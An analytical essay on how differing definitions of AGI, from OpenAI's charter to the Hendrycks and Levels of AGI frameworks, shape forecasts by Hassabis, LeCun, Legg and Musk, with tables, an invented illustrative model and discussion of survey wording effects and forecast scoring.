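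Some of a system's strengths can also hide its weaknesses. A large context window, for example, can make up for a lack of long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they do not scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

### What changes if AGI becomes "human-level AI"

LeCun objects to calling human-level intelligence "general". Most of these milestones would survive the change of name he suggests, but so would their gaps:

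| Milestone | Tasks | Level | Time and cost | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | Not set | Not named |
| Reported $100 billion test | Anything that earns money | Enough to produce the profit | Costs reduce profit | OpenAI, then a panel |
| Brockman's statement | Not set | Not set | Not set | Each user |
| Chen and colleagues | Many cognitive domains | Individual people, including experts | Left out on purpose | Not named |
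| *Levels of AGI* | Most cognitive tasks | Percentiles of skilled adults | Not set | Not named |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive abilities | A well-educated adult | Separate speed tests, no cost limit | Anyone |

LeCun's objection would not have helped the OpenAI–Microsoft panel, because neither the charter's definition nor the profit test assumes that humans are general. The panel would have faced the same difficulties under either name. Goldfeder and colleagues make a more relevant complaint, that OpenAI's definition is impossible to assess. The companies' decision to use dates instead gives that complaint some support.

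The new name would slightly improve Brockman's claim. "Welcome to the era of human-level AI" would make people wonder which humans he means and at which tasks, and LeCun could reply with his examples of driving and housework.

The objection is a bigger problem for the Nature argument. Chen told Johnson that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". If humans have none, as LeCun believes, we can't infer from this whether LLMs do. Chen and colleagues call his kind of view coherent and interesting but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. About three weeks later, LeCun and his co-authors made that view the basis of their paper. Still, LLMs can be compared with people without using the word "general", and the question in the commentary's title is about "human-level intelligence".

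Morris and colleagues could relabel the general systems in *Levels of AGI* "broad" and keep the percentiles. Hendrycks and colleagues would have even less to change, because they already say that their definition is about "human-level AI". "Human-level cognitive AI" would be more accurate, though. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities from the psychological theory.

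LeCun's other objection, that human ability is a poor limit for AI, applies to the Hendrycks score whatever it is called. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so a model that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher in that subject. The score also gives little weight to how quickly a model adapts. The card-sorting ability is worth 1 point in 100, though induction and long-term memory storage, which together are worth another 14, also involve learning something new.

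Renaming AGI "human-level AI" would not satisfy some critics, because the field would still have a single goal, no more specific than before. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) recommends that the field choose several specific goals and let more people help choose them.

The new name would also avoid implying, as "general" seems to, that a system can handle tasks nobody has tested it on. We often make that assumption about people, because someone who passes a hard accounting exam can usually learn next year's tax rules. AI's abilities are too uneven for the assumption to be safe. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the psychological approach measures coverage of known abilities and does not require transfer to new conditions. The firm that wants an AI accountant would have to test the system on tax rules it had never seen.

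## How the definition of AGI moves the forecast date

In January 2026, Hassabis said that AGI was five to ten years away, and in October he said two to three. He also gave other dates, both earlier and in between, which make it less clear how much he changed his mind. A forecast of AGI depends on what counts as AGI. Differences in definition explain part of the gap between Hassabis and LeCun, but probably not much of the change in Hassabis's own dates.

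### Hassabis's dates

The third column of this table counts forward from when he spoke.

| When | Forecast | Calendar years | What AGI meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3–5 years | 2028–2030 | All human cognitive abilities |
| 2025, Paris | 50% by the end of the decade | By 2030 | All human cognitive abilities |
| Spring 2025 | 5–10 years, perhaps sooner | 2030–2035 | All human cognitive abilities |
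| December 2025 | 5–10 years | Late 2030 to late 2035 | Not reported |
| January 2026, Davos, with Amodei | "Same kind of timeline" as in Paris | By 2030 | All human cognitive abilities |
| January 2026, Davos, interview | 5–10 years | 2031–2036 | Cognitive abilities plus physical skill |
| February 2026, India | "Maybe" 5–8 years | 2031–2034 | All human cognitive abilities |
| April 2026 | "Very good chance" within 5 years | By spring 2031 | All human cognitive abilities |
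| May 2026 | 2030, give or take a year | 2029–2031 | "Really general" AI |
| October 2026 | 2–3 years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | The full range of human cognitive abilities |

Kahn reported one of the January forecasts as a 50% chance "within the decade", which could mean by 2030 or by 2036. A transcript from the World Economic Forum shows that Hassabis meant by 2030. When the moderator reminded him that in 2025 he had put the chance at 50% "by the end of the decade", he replied that he was "still on the same kind of timeline". Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), a summary of the session, also gives the end of the decade.

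That same week, Hassabis gave the longer range of five to ten years (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*). This does not fit well with an even chance of AGI by the end of 2030, which puts half of the probability before the longer range begins in January 2031.

The definition might explain this. In the interview with Kantrowitz, Hassabis included physical skill, and a system that also has to match elite athletes should take longer to build. But he had given much the same pair of forecasts in 2025 without mentioning athletes. In spring that year, he told TIME that AGI, which he defined as having all human cognitive capabilities, was "maybe" five to ten years out (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). He probably used "five to ten years" loosely for both definitions.

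Hassabis's forecast had already moved without any change in his definition. In January 2025 he thought AGI was "probably three to five years away", as Kantrowitz (2025) reports in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*. His criteria were the same then as later: all human cognitive abilities, consistent performance, and the ability to invent hypotheses, not just prove them. A few months later, the midpoint of his range was nearly four years further away.

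The midpoint of Hassabis's January 2025 range is January 2029, and the midpoint of his October 2026 range is about April 2029. By this measure, his forecast barely changed over those 21 months. The dramatic shortening appears only if the comparison starts with one of the longer forecasts he made in between.

He has also described his view as stable over a much longer period. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reports that in April 2026 he recalled Shane Legg predicting in 2010 that AGI would take about 20 years, and said "we're pretty much on track". According to Fortune (2023), in May 2023 he thought AGI could be a few years away, maybe within a decade, which is also compatible with 2030. This consistency is a little odd, because Hassabis has called the success of transformers with language a surprise, and a surprise of that size should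 change a forecast unless something else offsets it.

### Evidence or a changed definition

The change in Hassabis's forecast between May and October 2026 is better evidence of a real revision. In McDowell's automatic transcript of the May conversation at Stanford, Hassabis expects AGI in "20, 30 plus or minus a year", which must mean 2030. That is roughly three to five years from May, the same range The Wall Street Journal later gave as his earlier forecast. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports that in October he told the newspaper's magazine he expected AGI in two to three years and added, "I'm updating nearer and nearer".

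The passing of five months explains part of the drop from "three to five" to "two to three". But the middle of the range also moved from 2030 to spring 2029, so he brought the date forward by more than a year.

The reasons Hassabis gave in May were technical. He told Axios that he was increasingly confident the industry had found the right technical path, and that "we can see agents really happening now" (Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026)). He added that coding agents were making engineers much more productive, which he called "soft self-improvement" because the systems were not yet getting better on their own. At Stanford he mentioned agents that use tools, and said several things he had thought were further off were coming together.

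Progress with coding agents is relevant evidence because faster research brings every later milestone forward. At Davos, Hassabis was unsure whether AI could improve itself without human involvement. He also said that coding and mathematics are easier to automate than natural science, where testing a prediction may require an experiment. Progress with coding agents partly addresses his doubt about self-improvement but does little to address the difficulty of automating natural science.

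Hassabis's stated definition did not get easier to meet. In October, Kanchwala described it as the full range of human cognitive abilities, with the Einstein test as the way to check. So the evidence explains the earlier date better than a change in definition does, with two reservations.

Hassabis admitted to Axios that some of his terms were "a little bit provocative" because he wanted governments and economists to prepare. He was talking about phrases such as "the foothills of the singularity", not his dates, but a forecaster who wants people to act quickly has a reason to stress the early end of a range.

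The other is that outsiders can't see how strictly he applies the definition. In April he still listed continual learning, long-term planning, memory and consistency as missing, and said that the returns from scaling were "a bit less" than at the start. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) describes a similar list from another conversation that month. DeepMind had not announced solutions to these problems by October. Hassabis may have seen unpublished progress, or he may now expect less of a system before calling it AGI, even if he words the definition the same way.

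His forecast also depends on breakthroughs, which makes such a narrow range hard to justify. If AGI needs two independent breakthroughs, a 50% chance of having both by 2030 requires a 71% chance of each, since 0.71² ≈ 0.50. With five independent gaps to close, each would need a chance of about 87%. The gaps are probably connected, since a better memory might help with both planning and continual learning, so the required chances are lower than this. Still, researchers are far better at estimating how long it will take to scale a known method than how long it will take to find an unknown one.

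In 2025, Hassabis told TIME he was "pretty sure" that AI would soon be able to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, and that this would not meet his test for AGI. His prediction came true in November 2026, when Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, with Claude. The proof came after Hassabis's October forecast, so it cannot have caused it. By his own account, nor should it bring his forecast date much closer, because he had expected something like it.

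### LeCun, Legg and Musk

Hassabis at least kept forecasting roughly the same thing. The other people in the dispute gave dates for quite different events.

| Who and when | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, October 2024 | Human-level AI | Several years, perhaps a decade, possibly much longer |
| LeCun, December 2025 | AGI | Not in "a year or two" |
| LeCun, December 2025 | Cat- or dog-level AI | 5–10 years, if all goes well |
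| LeCun, December 2025 | Human-level AI | 20 years or more, if unforeseen obstacles appear |
| LeCun, February 2026 | Superintelligence | "Possibly not" in his lifetime |
| LeCun, spring 2026 | Being convinced of a good path to human-level AI | Within 5 years, "at the very best" |
| Legg, December 2025 | "Minimal AGI" | As early as 2028 |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human | 2025 or 2026 |
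| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | 2026 or 2027 |
| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than all of humanity together | About 2030 or 2031 |

In spring 2026, Hassabis and LeCun both gave five-year forecasts, but for different events. Hassabis meant that AGI would probably exist "within the next five years", while LeCun meant that "within five years" researchers might believe they knew how to build human-level AI. *Yann LeCun Declares LLMs a 'Dead End' for Human-Level AI* quotes him as adding that the work would be slow and was "almost certainly much harder than we think". He gave no date for human-level AI itself.

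LeCun's February answer is even easier to misread. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) reports that he said "Possibly not in mine" when asked at the AI summit in Delhi about superintelligence arriving soon. He must have meant his lifetime, and he was 65. But superintelligence is a higher bar than human-level AI, for which he has suggested much earlier dates. At the same summit he called expectations of AGI overblown and, according to Capacity's *Yann LeCun slams AGI hype, says human-level AI is years away* (2026), thought it was still years away. That is consistent with the forecast from Hassabis, who was also there and said "maybe in the next five to eight years", as quoted in CEOInterviews' *Demis Hassabis on AGI*.

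We can't infer when to expect human-level AI from either man's view on whether humans are general. Since at least 2019, LeCun has denied that human intelligence is general, yet in October 2024 he lectured at Columbia University on how machines could reach human-level intelligence (Currin, 2024, *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*). That same month he wrote on X that this would take several years, if not a decade, though it could take much longer. The next spring Hassabis, who thinks humans are extremely general, said five to ten years, which is close to the near end of LeCun's range.

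LeCun's dates are later because he thinks more difficult work remains. According to the description of his December interview on The Information Bottleneck, he regards reaching dog-level intelligence as the hardest problem in AI, harder than getting from there to human level. A dog can predict what will happen when it jumps onto a sofa, and it learned this without text. If LeCun is right, the industry has done the easier parts first, and AI's achievements in law exams and mathematics do not show that most of the work is finished. If he is wrong, and a dog's abilities turn out to be one gap among several, Hassabis's dates are more plausible. The two would still disagree about how difficult the remaining work is even if they agreed on terminology.

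Legg's date is earlier than most of Hassabis's because his standard is lower. According to The Decoder, Legg's minimal AGI only has to handle many human cognitive tasks, which he thought agents might manage by 2028. He and Hassabis could therefore agree about the pace of research and still give dates several years apart. Their dates nearly converged in October, when Hassabis gave a range that also started in 2028, though his standard was still far higher. Either Hassabis has become more optimistic than Legg was, or he expects the step from typical human ability to Einstein's to be short.

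Musk named the event in his 2024 forecast, but "smarter than the smartest human" is no easier to check than AGI. AI has since solved problems that defeated the best mathematicians, but it still makes mistakes on questions that are easy for people, so whether he was right depends on which of these someone counts. In January 2026 he repeated the forecast with a date about a year later than before. The same day, he gave a date about four years later still for AI smarter than everyone together, which shows how much the choice of threshold can matter.

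### An invented example

None of these forecasters has published a model that lets someone change only the definition of AGI, so the example here is invented. Suppose that at the start of 2026 AI can do 60% of human cognitive tasks and 20% of physical ones, and that each share has been rising by 10 percentage points a year and will keep doing so. Suppose also that there are as many cognitive tasks as physical ones.

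| Definition of AGI | Date |
|---|---|
| Most cognitive tasks | Already passed, at the start of 2025 |
| 95% of cognitive tasks | Mid-2029 |
| All cognitive tasks | Start of 2030 |
| 95% of all tasks together | Start of 2033 |
| 95% of physical tasks | Mid-2033 |

For example, cognitive tasks need another 35 points to reach 95%, which takes three and a half years. Physical tasks need another 75 points, which takes seven and a half years.

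Five people who each used a different one of these definitions could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree by more than eight years about when AGI arrives. The person using the first definition would say that AGI is already here, as some people did in 2026, while the person using the fifth might call that view delusional.

The date also doesn't show that AI can meet the fourth definition, which is a flawed one, while still unable to do some physical work. By the start of 2033 AI can do every cognitive task but only 90% of the physical ones, so the average is 95%. The remaining 10% of physical tasks might include plumbing and nursing.

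The example also shows that changing the definition can move the forecast date more than major new evidence does. If new results convinced everyone that AI was gaining 15 points a year from the start of 2026, it would reach 95% of cognitive tasks in spring 2028, about 14 months earlier than before. Keeping the original pace but also requiring 95% of physical tasks would make the date four years later.

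The steady pace is the least realistic assumption, especially near the end. The last tasks are likely to be the hardest, or people would have automated them sooner. If progress on cognitive tasks slowed to 5 points a year after 90%, AI would reach 95% at the start of 2030 and 100% at the start of 2031. Because Hassabis's definition specifies "and I mean all," his date depends heavily on those last few points, where the trend is least useful for forecasting.

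### How much wording matters in practice

A 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts found a much larger effect than any in the example. It covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One group estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. Another group estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2116.

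Automating every occupation is no harder than automating every task, so the 69-year difference is not reasonable. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do surgery and every other job. The date for occupations should therefore be the same or earlier. The second group had first considered particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and may have thought of difficulties that the word "task" did not bring to mind.

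The year before, the dates had been 2060 and 2164. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4, and the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier. The choice between "tasks" and "occupations" changed the date by five times as much.

These answers are outdated as forecasts, because the respondents had seen none of the progress of 2025 and 2026, but they are still good evidence that wording affects forecasts. Hundreds of experts gave incompatible dates for what is logically almost the same event. A difference of a few years between Hassabis and LeCun, or between Hassabis's own forecasts in January and May, could therefore easily come from how an interviewer phrased the question.

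The forecasting site Metaculus reduces this problem by writing down what would settle each question. It has separate questions for "weakly general" and "general" AI. The weaker standard includes a convincing text conversation, a good score on a school mathematics exam, and learning the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from at most about 100 hours of play. The stronger one includes a robot that can assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. Forecasters who think robot hands are several years behind language models should give the second question a later date, and anyone reading the two forecasts can see why. But the criteria are somewhat arbitrary, since assembling the car or learning the game would be little evidence of whether a system could come up with general relativity.

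### Making two forecasts comparable

Kanchwala points out that in January 2025 Amodei also spoke of two to three years, for AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks". Hassabis gave the same number 21 months later, so Amodei's forecast meant 2027 or the start of 2028, while Hassabis's meant late 2028 or 2029. They also had different systems in mind, because an AI could meet Amodei's description and still fail the Einstein test. Hassabis himself had complained in *TIME* that such dates depend on the definition and that some people had watered it down, perhaps to raise money.

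A usable forecast therefore needs a calendar date and a probability. Hassabis may think "five to ten years" has a 50% chance of being right, or a 90% chance. He told TIME that he had a probability distribution in mind, but a range without a percentage does not show its shape. This matters for LeCun's forecasts as well. Two people can both see an even chance of human-level AI by 2035, but if only one of them sees a 30% chance of it taking until 2060 or later, they have good reason to plan differently.

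A forecast also has to specify an event that both sides would recognize, including whether a laboratory demonstration is enough or the system has to be on sale. FutureSearch published forecasts of this kind about LeCun's company, including a median date of March 2028 for its first public release and a 21% chance that by 2028 a world model will beat the leading LLMs on a real benchmark. The second forecast would be even better if it specified the benchmark, but it addresses the central question of LeCun's research, and people can check it without deciding what "general" means.

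Hassabis and LeCun could do the same. Suppose each gave a probability that by the end of 2030 a household robot on sale to the public will load the dishwasher in 95 out of 100 kitchens it has never seen, without remote help. If Hassabis said 70% and LeCun 30%, and such a robot appeared, a standard scoring method would square the difference between each probability and 100%. Hassabis would get 0.09 and LeCun 0.49, and the lower score is better. If no such robot appeared, the scores would be reversed. One result could be luck, so they would need several such questions, some about robots and others about abilities such as continual learning or posing a conjecture that mathematicians choose to work on.
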